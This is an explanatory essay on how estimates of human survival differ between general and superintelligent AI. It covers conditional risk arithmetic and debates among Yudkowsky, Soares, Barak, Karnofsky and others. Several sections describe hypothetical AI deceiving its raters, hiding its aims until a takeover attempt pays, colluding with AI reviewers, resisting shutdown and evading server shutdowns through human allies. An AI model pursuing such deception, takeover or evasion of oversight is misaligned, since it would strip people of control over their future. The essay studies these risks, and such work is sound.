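# Do superintelligent AI and general AI call for different estimates of human survival?

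## What the two estimates are about

Researchers, executives and forecasters who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. They call this estimate P(doom), short for "probability of doom", and the practice spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The estimate is a personal judgement, and Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific method for calculating such odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, has given a figure himself, but he told CNN that anyone who does so is "just making a wild guess".

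People compare these guesses, but the comparison is misleading when the speakers have different things in mind. One may mean any AI, another a machine about as capable as a person, and another a machine far more capable than all of us. Speakers also differ over what counts as doom, the time period, and what they take for granted. Some of the gap between published figures comes from these differences and would remain even if everyone agreed on how dangerous each kind of machine is.

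In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment-science team at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put his own estimate of the chance at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In October, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he sees about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems".

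Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50% do not imply that Irving is five times as worried. Hubinger gave a minimum with no upper limit, and his estimate covers only ten years. He spoke of AI without naming a kind, although Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* adds that he thinks the risk from present models is low and fears a superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. Irving named superintelligence as the cause of death and set no date for it. He does mention the next two to ten years, but as the period in which human actions will decide the outcome. Others commonly treat his 50% as the chance of death *if* someone builds superintelligence. His own sentence has no "if", so this reading is open to some doubt, which matters for the arithmetic.

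Hubinger and Irving do at least count the same outcome, the death of every human being. Many pairs of estimates fail that test too.

### AI of any kind, general AI and superintelligence

The widest class includes every AI system, present or future, whatever its ability. A definition in United States law fits this class well. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans define. That includes spam filters and chatbots, and would include a machine that could run a country, so risk from AI in general is a broad category. Scribner divides the feared routes to catastrophe into people turning very powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, but a weapon does not always require a broadly capable machine. A terrorist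 who designed a pathogen with a specialised biology program would add to the risk from AI in general, even if the program could do nothing else.

General AI, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that a capable person can do. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding definition. It is an introduction to the subject published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence to end in disaster. It describes the leading companies' goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from hard problems in theoretical physics to social situations. How demanding this is depends on who "a human" is, since one capable person cannot do both frontier physics and high diplomacy. A machine that matched the best person in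 every field would already outdo every individual alive, and whether to call that general AI or something more is a matter of taste. Surveys of researchers often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning AI at or above human level, though its definition changes from survey to survey.

Newcomers sometimes read "general AI" as "AI in general". Any catastrophe that general AI causes counts toward the risk from AI in general, so over any given period that risk is at least as large as the risk from general AI. It may well be larger, because it also includes the risk from narrower systems, such as a biology program used by a terrorist. Someone who hears "5% from general AI" and repeats it as "5% from AI in general" is implicitly assuming that narrower systems add no risk.

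Superintelligent AI, or ASI, is at the top of the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describing it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This requires both a wide margin over humans and a wide range of domains. Programs that play the board game Go have had the margin for years, since the best human professionals can no longer beat them, but they aren't considered superintelligent because they excel in only one domain. Bensinger and colleagues define ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Military capacity is relevant because the domains that matter most for human survival are those in which a machine could win a conflict or make one unnecessary.

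Neither definition quantifies "greatly" or "substantially". Taken literally, Irving's phrase "smarter-than-human" would include a machine only slightly smarter than the best people, but his next sentence restates the same 50% as the odds of death from "superintelligent AI", so he appears to treat the terms as equivalent. Others might not, and an estimate for slightly superhuman machines could differ considerably from one for vastly superhuman machines.

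The expected time between AGI and superintelligence is another source of confusion. Scribner calls AGI the forerunner of superintelligence, and Bensinger and colleagues think that machines with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. Someone who shares that view will naturally include the effects of superintelligence in a figure for "AGI risk". Someone who expects machines to stay at human level for decades, or permanently, can use the same term for the risk during a long period without superintelligence.

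### Disputed labels in 2026

People who agreed on the definitions would still argue over which machines meet them. OpenAI began to release its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and some at the company have hinted that it begins the age of AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI systems, scored Astra highly but declined to call it AGI. Both views are compatible with defining AGI as a system that can do the full range of a capable person's intellectual work, because no set of puzzles covers that range and observers differ over how much a good score on one set implies about the rest.

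Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived affects risk estimates. Many people estimate the risk assuming that somebody builds AGI. Someone who thinks AGI already exists must treat that estimate as a plain forecast, while for someone who thinks AGI is ten years off, it still depends on AGI being built. The two might give the same percentage and disagree about how much danger the world is in.

In the United States, the word "superintelligence" has also acquired a broader official meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order gives the new term the statutory meaning of artificial intelligence, which covers even systems such as spam filters. A few days before the signing, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the plan as an attempt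 to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Business Today's account explains the term as a theoretical stage beyond AGI, then quotes the order, which applies it to every AI system.

Policy titles now use "super intelligence" too. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, the most advanced models that companies have or are developing. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Neither title is evidence that the government thinks superintelligence in Bostrom's sense exists.

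The legal effect so far is small. According to Arnold & Porter, the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. Trump also wants the term used outside government. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could be challenged in court on free-speech grounds. If the usage spreads, a company's statement about its "super intelligence risks" could refer to a faulty customer-service bot. Anyone who collects estimates from American sources will have to check which sense the speaker meant.

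### Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control

Extinction means the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive. *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* likewise distinguishes an AI that makes humanity extinct from one that leaves it "forever unable to achieve its full potential".

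Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems around them. A temporary loss, such as engineers losing control of a group of programs for a weekend, is not an existential catastrophe. If humanity loses control permanently, that counts as one even if nobody dies, because people would no longer decide their own future. The AI systems might then kill everyone, ignore people, or keep them in comfort. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects separate sets of historical benchmarks for AI risk, one for human extinction and one for AI capturing humanity's available resources.

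Few speakers are as careful. Scribner reports that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Collapse is the hardest of these to classify, because a civilisation might recover from it, and the event would then be terrible but not existential. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's at Anthropic, wrote in the same week that developers believe their technology could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Including those other outcomes might raise the probability slightly or double it, depending on which ones he considers similarly bad.

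The abbreviation "x-risk" adds to the confusion. It usually stands for existential risk from any source, including asteroids and engineered diseases, but the mathematician Timothy Gowers says at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he will use it only for extinction by AI. Somebody who copied a percentage for "x-risk" from his essay into a list of existential-risk estimates would be mixing two quantities.

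All this bears directly on survival. The probability that humanity survives AI is one minus the probability that AI causes extinction. It is tempting to take a published P(doom) and subtract that from one instead. For a speaker who uses "doom" for existential catastrophe, the relation is

P(doom) = P(extinction) + P(catastrophe that leaves people alive),

and so

P(survival) = 1 − P(doom) + P(catastrophe that leaves people alive).

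Subtracting P(doom) from one gives the chance of survival only if the speaker uses "doom" to mean extinction alone or thinks that every catastrophe would end in extinction. Otherwise the subtraction gives a lower limit, because some catastrophes would leave survivors. Survival in this sense includes even life under the permanent rule of machines. The estimate also covers only AI, so an estimate of humanity's chance of surviving the century would have to include the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as well.

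### Conditional and unconditional estimates

A conditional estimate is the probability of an outcome given that some event happens, such as the chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence. An unconditional estimate makes no such assumption, so it has to include the chance that the event never happens. The same person can give very different numbers for the two.

Suppose a forecaster sees three possible futures. In the first, somebody builds superintelligence. In the second, somebody builds general AI but not superintelligence. In the third, only narrower systems exist. She estimates how likely each future is, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be within it.

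| Future (all figures invented) | Chance of this future | Chance of catastrophe within it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 60% | 40% | 24.0% |
| General AI, no superintelligence | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Neither | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All futures | 100% | | 25.6% |

Her unconditional risk is the sum of the products, 25.6%. Her risk given superintelligence is the 40% in the table. To get her risk given *at least* general AI, she leaves out the future with neither, adds the other two products and divides by the chance that one of those two futures occurs, which gives (24.0 + 1.5) / 90, or 28.3%.

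The forecaster can truthfully report 5%, 25.6%, 28.3% or 40% without changing her mind about anything. If someone asks her for "the risk from AGI", 5% is right for general AI that never leads to superintelligence, and 28.3% is right for a world in which somebody builds general AI and superintelligence may or may not follow. Nearly all of the 28.3% comes from superintelligence. Readers therefore learn little about the risk from human-level machines from an estimate "given AGI" unless the forecaster also states how likely those machines are to lead to superintelligent ones.

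The unconditional figure can also change while the forecaster's opinion of how dangerous the machines are stays the same. Suppose governments agree on a treaty, and she lowers the chance of superintelligence from 60% to 20% and raises the chance of general AI alone by the same 40 percentage points. Her unconditional risk falls to 11.6% and her risk given at least general AI falls to 12.8%, but her risk given superintelligence is still 40%. Reporters who saw only the unconditional figures might write that she had become more relaxed about AI, although she had changed only her forecast of what people would build.

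In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania suggested that much of the probability of survival in real expert forecasts may belong to futures in which AI never becomes superhuman. Another commenter suspected that some optimists are counting on governments to ban or restrain the technology. A third argued that if low forecasts of doom already assume regulation, nobody can use them to argue that regulation is unnecessary. The logic is sound, but the commenters offered no evidence of how many forecasters reason this way. A low figure could just as well come from someone who thinks superintelligence would be fairly safe, and readers can't tell which from a single unconditional number.

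The invented figures also show how much the choice of outcome matters. If half of the catastrophes in every future left some people alive, the forecaster's unconditional chance of human survival would be 87.2%, and her chance given superintelligence would be 80%. Carelessly subtracting the chance of catastrophe from 100% would give 74.4% and 60%.

Some estimates depend on narrower conditions than "if somebody builds it". Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding and methods. They make no claim there about superintelligence built later with better methods. In the lectures that accompany Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something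 like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better. His estimate is similar to Irving's 50%, but it is for takeover rather than death, and it assumes that people act recklessly, a condition absent from Irving's sentence.

The same arithmetic could reconcile Irving's figure with Hubinger's if Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence. Someone who accepted that estimate, and who saw a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive and settle humanity's fate within ten years, would put the risk of extinction in that decade at 15%, which agrees with Hubinger's "more than 10%". Any chance of such an arrival above 20% would give a risk above 10%. But Irving's sentence contains no "if". Read literally, it gives the overall risk, so his conditional estimate must be higher than 50% unless he is certain that superintelligence is coming. With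 a 60% chance that somebody builds it, the risk given superintelligence would be about 83%, more than thirty percentage points higher than on the first reading.

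## Why superintelligence could be more dangerous than human-level AI

Anyone who considers superintelligence riskier than human-level AI needs to explain why the extra ability adds danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue that humanity could probably survive the harms that people might inflict with ever more capable AI tools, such as wars, engineered diseases and police states. They consider the risk from systems that could permanently disempower humanity greater and harder to reverse, a distinction that many other worried researchers also make.

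Five arguments suggest that superintelligence could be more dangerous than human-level AI. They concern power, supervision, the lack of a second attempt, speed and aims. The arguments depend on one another, because even a machine that could defeat every army would pose little threat if it had no reason to fight or if people could easily switch it off.

### Power

A single AI system about as able as one capable person would be a weak opponent, because billions of people would control the weapons, power stations and off switches. This argument does not cover large numbers of such systems. A superintelligent system could invent technology and plans that people could not counter, and the side with far better technology usually wins. Humanity could therefore lose a conflict with superintelligence even if it could survive one with human-level AI.

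Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would give them about two hundred years of thinking. Fighting them would be like sending an 11th-century army against a 21st-century one, and they could prepare many attacks at once, of which only one would have to work. Bensinger and colleagues concede that inventors also have to run tests, so invention wouldn't speed up as much as thinking. But they expect a fast thinker to plan carefully and rely on simulations, as designers of space probes do because real tests are so expensive. They also expect it to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, since experiments on small things finish sooner.

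Critics deny that intelligence leads so directly to power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They divide intelligence into capability, roughly what a system can do, and power, roughly how far it can change its surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A brilliant strategist without an army, for example, has great capability but little power. According to Velikov's summary of the essay, they attribute humanity's power more to its tools than to raw intelligence. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world.

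People have been slow to rely on AI where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that a company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in its internal tests but then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Even without safety worries, factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

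In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to extinction. When one species has wiped out another, they write, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the environment. AI can't yet do any of these alone. People supply its electricity and chips, and an AI system could do without them only if machines ran the mines, shipping, chip factories and power plants. Until then, a superintelligent system would have a reason to keep people alive, much as people have a reason to keep the plants that make their oxygen. People could also intervene at each step toward such an automated economy or toward autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

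These replies are better reasons to expect a delay than to expect humans to win. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI that is advanced but not superintelligent, and they decline to predict what comes after it because they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff. Their evidence of slow adoption concerns systems that people have to install. A system that broke into the power grid would not need a regulator's approval, though breaking in might be hard. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, also disputes the forecast of slow adoption.

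The checkpoints protect people only if somebody notices them and is willing to stop. Mine owners automate to save money, and no single mine would seem like the point at which to stop. Bensinger and colleagues expect a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable or stay unnoticed until it could strike. They also doubt that being useful to it would protect people for long, since people kept working horses only until they had cars. One example in the Noema essay partly works against its thesis. To show that intelligence does not decide extinctions, Richards and colleagues cite the spread of plants in the Late Devonian, which changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three quarters of all species. The plants would have contributed to those extinctions without fighting other species, and Bensinger and colleagues fear that a superintelligent system's building projects could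 likewise overheat or poison the planet as a side effect.

### Supervision

Developers train today's chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the system's answers and training adjusts it to give answers they would rate highly. The method can be no better than the raters' judgement. Superintelligent AI would produce plans and inventions whose reasoning and long-term effects nobody could understand, so raters would reward whatever looked good to them, including bad or deceptive work.

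Training an AI on human ratings could even teach it to deceive. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, on his blog Cold Takes, that misinformed raters will sometimes penalize a system for telling the truth and reward it for an answer that fools them.

Raters already make such mistakes with weaker systems, and Bensinger and colleagues name flattery as one result. But a doctor who doubts a human-level system's treatment plan can look up the evidence or ask a colleague. If a superintelligent system designed a drug from biology that no human had learned, she could only check it by giving it to patients and waiting, and she would miss any harm that took twenty years to appear. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence. It acknowledged in the announcement, which Bensinger and colleagues quote, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise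 AI systems much smarter than us". The company disbanded the team ten months later.

AI can help people with the checking, however. One system can look for flaws in another's work and explain them to a human judge, and finding a flaw often takes less skill than avoiding it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, expects this kind of help. His essay *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and rejects their picture of AI as either too weak to help much with safety research or too dangerous to trust with it. He expects several companies to produce many systems between those extremes, and society to get better at controlling AI by using them. Other safeguards don't require anyone to follow a system's reasoning. Velikov lists several from *AI as Normal Technology*, including fail-safes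 and limiting a system's access to what its task requires.

How much AI reviewers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous plan in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one plan in a thousand. If they are copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same plans, and the failure rate could stay close to one in ten. Reviewers might also collude with the system they review. Barak thinks developers can measure this and track it over time. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, reject the idea of having superintelligences police one another. They see no way to make any of them care about people, and they argue that humanity would have only one chance to find out whether the arrangement worked.

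### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method won't work for superintelligence. They divide AI development into the period before any AI system is strong enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and the period after, when some system or group of systems could kill everyone if it pursued that end. Developers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, in conditions that no test has reproduced. Methods often fail the first time they are used in new conditions, and a failure in the second period would leave nobody to learn from it.

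Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI system before it becomes superintelligent to testing a colleague called Bob before making him dictator of a country. Bob could first act as pretend dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour would prove little. Researchers could try to trick an AI system into believing that it could take over, but they would only be testing a system weak enough to fall for the trick. They could also study its inner workings to predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rest on an untested theory of how those workings change as the system becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers have sometimes succeeded on the first try, as with some space probes, but they think those engineers understood their machines far better than anyone understands AI.

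Barak replies that there will be a long series of Bobs, each given a real job slightly bigger than the last one's. They might start with an intern's work, then do a manager's, and eventually perhaps govern an actual town. If these systems tended to pursue hidden aims, some would slip up, because hiding would require perfection and current systems are not perfect at anything. People would see increasingly large failures and could learn from each, though Barak doesn't promise that they will. Humanity, he writes, "is still perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". In the discussion under his post, another participant questioned whether the change of conditions matters so much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia and a new situation may resemble the old one in the relevant respects.

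Gradual progress in an AI system's abilities is less reassuring if its behaviour changes suddenly. Another participant imagined a system whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which behaves without any warning signs for 22 days, then makes an attempt when it estimates its chance at 23%. A cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chance by five points, so that it makes its attempt on day 18, when the real chance is 18%. If the company contained the system, researchers could study it, but they would still have to find a training method that worked when the real chance was above 23%.

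A third participant raised the possibility of a wider gap, in which systems can reliably hide their aims at a much lower level of ability than takeover requires. Researchers could then study hidden aims only in systems too weak to hide them well, and their findings would have to carry over to stronger ones. Barak agreed that such scheming is among the hardest things to study but thought current systems could still yield useful findings. His better answer is that many copies of many companies' models will be in use, and if each copy weighs its chances separately, some will misjudge them and get caught. The strength of that answer depends on how independently the copies act.

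### Speed

AI research is intellectual work, much of it programming. Once AI systems can do that work, better systems will help produce still better ones sooner, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Governments and safety researchers would still notice problems and agree on responses at human speed. If the loop runs fast, they will have very little time to do so before AI systems become impossible for people to correct.

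Bensinger and colleagues see few obstacles to AI advancing from human level to superintelligence. The birth canal limited how large the human brain could evolve to be, but engineers can give an AI system ten times the computing power largely by connecting ten times as many chips. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Scher and colleagues think that automated AI research might lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. On this argument, human-level AI is dangerous mainly because it may build such systems, so their proposed treaty would halt development before anyone builds general AI that can automate the research.

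Barak has put the counterargument partly in numbers. Suppose that each new model needs only a fraction *c* of the computing that the previous one needed, and is still more intelligent. If the first training run takes eight months and *c* is one half, the following runs take four months, two months, one month and so on. The total for the whole series is

8 / (1 − *c*) = 16 months.

That is fast, but much slower than the overnight leap in some stories. The answer also depends heavily on *c*. The same formula gives 80 months when *c* is 0.9, and if *c* is 1 or more, the runs never get shorter.

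He doubted that *c* would be small for long. Getting more computing from the same electricity requires new chips and data centres, which take time to build. Ways to get more intelligence from the same computing are also hard to find. Even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mainly let researchers use more of the hardware they already had. He therefore expected AI's contributions to keep progress on its existing exponential course rather than speed it up. He held this view in 2025 and allowed that evidence over the following years might change it.

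The need for real-world experiments may limit AI progress more than chips do. AlphaZero taught itself chess and similar games in hours, because a computer can simulate millions of games without endangering anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction but took more than two decades because each round of practice put people in danger. Drugs and economic policies also have to be tested on people.

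These limits would slow medicine or transport more than AI research, whose experiments run on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the pace of research matters little because harm comes from deployment, which is slow. But a company that used its best system only in its own laboratories would avoid most of that delay, and Barak agrees that a world with no competition and only such internal use would be risky. Not everyone would find his sixteen months comforting, either. One participant in the discussion also expects continuous progress, but thinks it will be too fast for people to catch one AI system seizing a company's data centres and learn from it before another succeeds permanently.

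### Aims

Bostrom (2012) defended two theses about why a powerful system might do harm that its makers did not intend. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same things help with nearly all final goals. For example, gaining resources and staying switched on would help a system whether its goal was to prove theorems or to make money. A system could pursue these intermediate goals without having feelings or an instinct for survival. In an example from Bensinger and colleagues, a machine has the goal of moving a ball up a hill, and a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is.

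Human-level AI might have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but acting on them would rarely pay. Suppose that, measured by the system's own goal, a successful takeover would gain it *G* compared with continued obedience, and a failed attempt would cost it *L*. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt pays when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a system would gain nine times as much from a successful rebellion as it would lose from a failed one, its expected gain exceeds its expected loss when the chance of success is above 10%. A system with a 1% chance does better to obey, while one with the same goal and a 95% chance does better to rebel. Years of obedience from the weaker system would therefore be little evidence that the stronger one would obey.

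Greater ability also makes small errors in a system's aims more dangerous. A weak system told to raise a company's profits may produce some unpleasant advertising, but a superintelligent one could find ways to raise them that its makers never thought to forbid. A commenter on Barak's post concluded that training could keep that error just as small from one model to the next and still end in disaster.

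All this assumes that the system's aims are wrong. Bostrom's theses show only that a superintelligent system *could* have a harmful goal. The claim that it probably would relies on how developers train AI. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that training on outward behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. Bensinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served the purpose well until people invented junk food.

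Critics answer that trained systems need not pursue goals so single-mindedly. A system might complete a task and stop, or accept shutdown as one of the rules of the job. Barak thinks developers have far more control over their models than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and more than parents have over a child they raise for 18 years. He writes that ChatGPT sometimes gets an answer wrong but doesn't do the equivalent of becoming an artist when its parents wanted a doctor. Current systems do sometimes lie and cheat, which he doesn't excuse. But developers can often trace this behaviour to something they rewarded, such as pleasing users or passing a programming test by any means, and that makes it easier to fix than an arbitrary goal with no known cause.

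Bensinger and colleagues unintentionally lend this reply some support when they complain that RLHF encourages local habits of behaviour instead of producing a consistent agent that robustly pursues the intended goal. A system made of local habits may not robustly pursue an *unintended* goal either. Their answer is that customers want AI that can finish long, difficult projects, which requires persisting through obstacles. As developers train for persistence, they may get the single-minded systems that they don't have today. Whether persistence on a task leads to resistance to shutdown is an empirical question that the general theses can't settle.

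### Sudden jumps and steady rises

The five arguments differ over how risk would grow as AI improves, and over how far the danger comes from present ways of training.

| Argument | How risk grows with ability | Dependence on current training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Steadily, as the odds in a conflict shift | None |
| Supervision | Steadily, as people lose the ability to check one field after another | Strong |
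| No second attempt | In a jump, when takeover becomes possible | Partial, since a good enough theory could replace some testing |
| Speed | Steadily with each new model, but perhaps within months | Little |
| Aims | Steadily through magnified errors, in a jump if a takeover attempt begins to pay | Strong for the claim that aims will be wrong, weak for the pull toward resources |

Someone persuaded mainly by the arguments that danger rises steadily with capability should expect a slightly superhuman system to be only slightly more dangerous than a human-level one. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies a jump in danger, but the jump need not come when a system first meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A system that was brilliant at hacking and biology but mediocre at everything else might be able to take over. Another might outdo people in virtually every field and still fail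 because it lacked robots or access to weapons. Barak adds that "takeover" is vague. An AI system that controlled only North Korea might be secure there, because most countries would not risk a nuclear war to remove it.

Aligning the first system capable of takeover would not end the danger, because developers would face the same problem with a smarter one a year later. Another participant described this as a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If each new model carried a 3% chance of final failure, the chance of at least one such failure over twenty models would be about 46%. An estimate of the risk "given superintelligence" therefore depends on whether the speaker means the first such system or all of them.

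Training methods affect the estimates differently. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as Scher and colleagues quote it, covers only superintelligence built with roughly current methods, as does Bensinger and colleagues' forecast. Barak thinks that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, people should expect it later and worry less about current systems. One critic replied that current methods and a new approach might both lead to superintelligence, and that a new approach could be found at any time. If the new approach included a reliable way to set a system's aims, the arguments from supervision and aims would be much weaker. The argument from power would still apply in another form, because a superintelligent system that obeyed its owner perfectly could win a conflict for its owner.

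## Risk without superintelligence, and protection by it

The argument from power treats a human-level AI system as a weak opponent because billions of people would outnumber it. But a company that owned such a system would run many copies. If the copies together could defeat humanity, or if people could lose control of their future without a fight, general AI might be nearly as dangerous as superintelligence. The estimate of human survival could even be higher with superintelligence than with general AI, because a superintelligent system that cared about people might protect them from dangers that human-level AI could do little about.

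### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He starts with a single system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that somebody builds it around 2036, and he takes his costs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report.

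In that report's framework, developers need far more computing power to create the system than to run it. When training ends, they can use the same amount of computing to run copies:

copies running for one year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky's estimates give several hundred million copies. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks their number could soon reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

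The result depends on how much less computing it takes to run the system than to train it. If a copy needed ten times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, perhaps because it reasoned at length before every answer, several hundred million copies would shrink to several tens of millions. He notes that a date after 2036 would make his numbers larger, which suggests that an earlier date would make them smaller. Still, a tenfold error would not invalidate the argument, because thirty million scientists and engineers who never slept would be a formidable organisation.

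Karnofsky's argument depends on an assumption about the copies' aims. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for later essays. His calculation therefore covers what the copies could do if they turned on people, but not how likely they are to turn. Large numbers would also make a conspiracy harder to hide. If 300 million copies were planning a revolt and each had a one-in-a-million chance of giving it away in a given year, people could expect about 300 disclosures that year. Karnofsky expects some warnings, but he doubts that scattered incidents would make the world stop using AI. He compares the copies to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together.

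People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky answers that the copies might persuade, pay or threaten human allies to rent property for them, or make a company's servers look busy with ordinary work while using them for their own ends. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory. Each of these steps is possible but takes time and can fail. Even if the copies won, people might not go extinct. As Richards and colleagues pointed out, AI systems still need people to supply them with electricity and chips, so the copies might keep many people alive and working, at least for a while.

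The scenario is also hard to classify. Hundreds of millions of skilled minds working day and night might, as a group, greatly outdo the best humans in nearly every field. One forecaster could reasonably call the group superintelligent even though no member is, while another could count the same events as a disaster caused by general AI. The two would then publish different estimates for each kind of AI despite expecting the same future.

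### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could lead to catastrophe without revolting against humans. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human police. If AI could do all of this work better and more cheaply, a company or a state could prosper while most people did not.

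A firm that insisted on human staff would lose business to firms that used AI instead. The early part of this shift requires much less than general AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot users give up their own judgement, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent machines. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want. But wages would lose nearly all their importance only if companies had general AI, and robots for manual work.

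Workers might get little warning before their wages collapse. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Shareholders could keep an income for longer, but they might still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

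AI systems need the least ability to begin influencing culture. They already write songs and stories and act as companions, and they need only be cheap, patient and good enough to take a large share of people's attention. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would no longer happen if AI systems could keep an ideology going among themselves. At that later stage, the systems would have to take part in culture independently, but the argument doesn't require them to be more brilliant than human writers.

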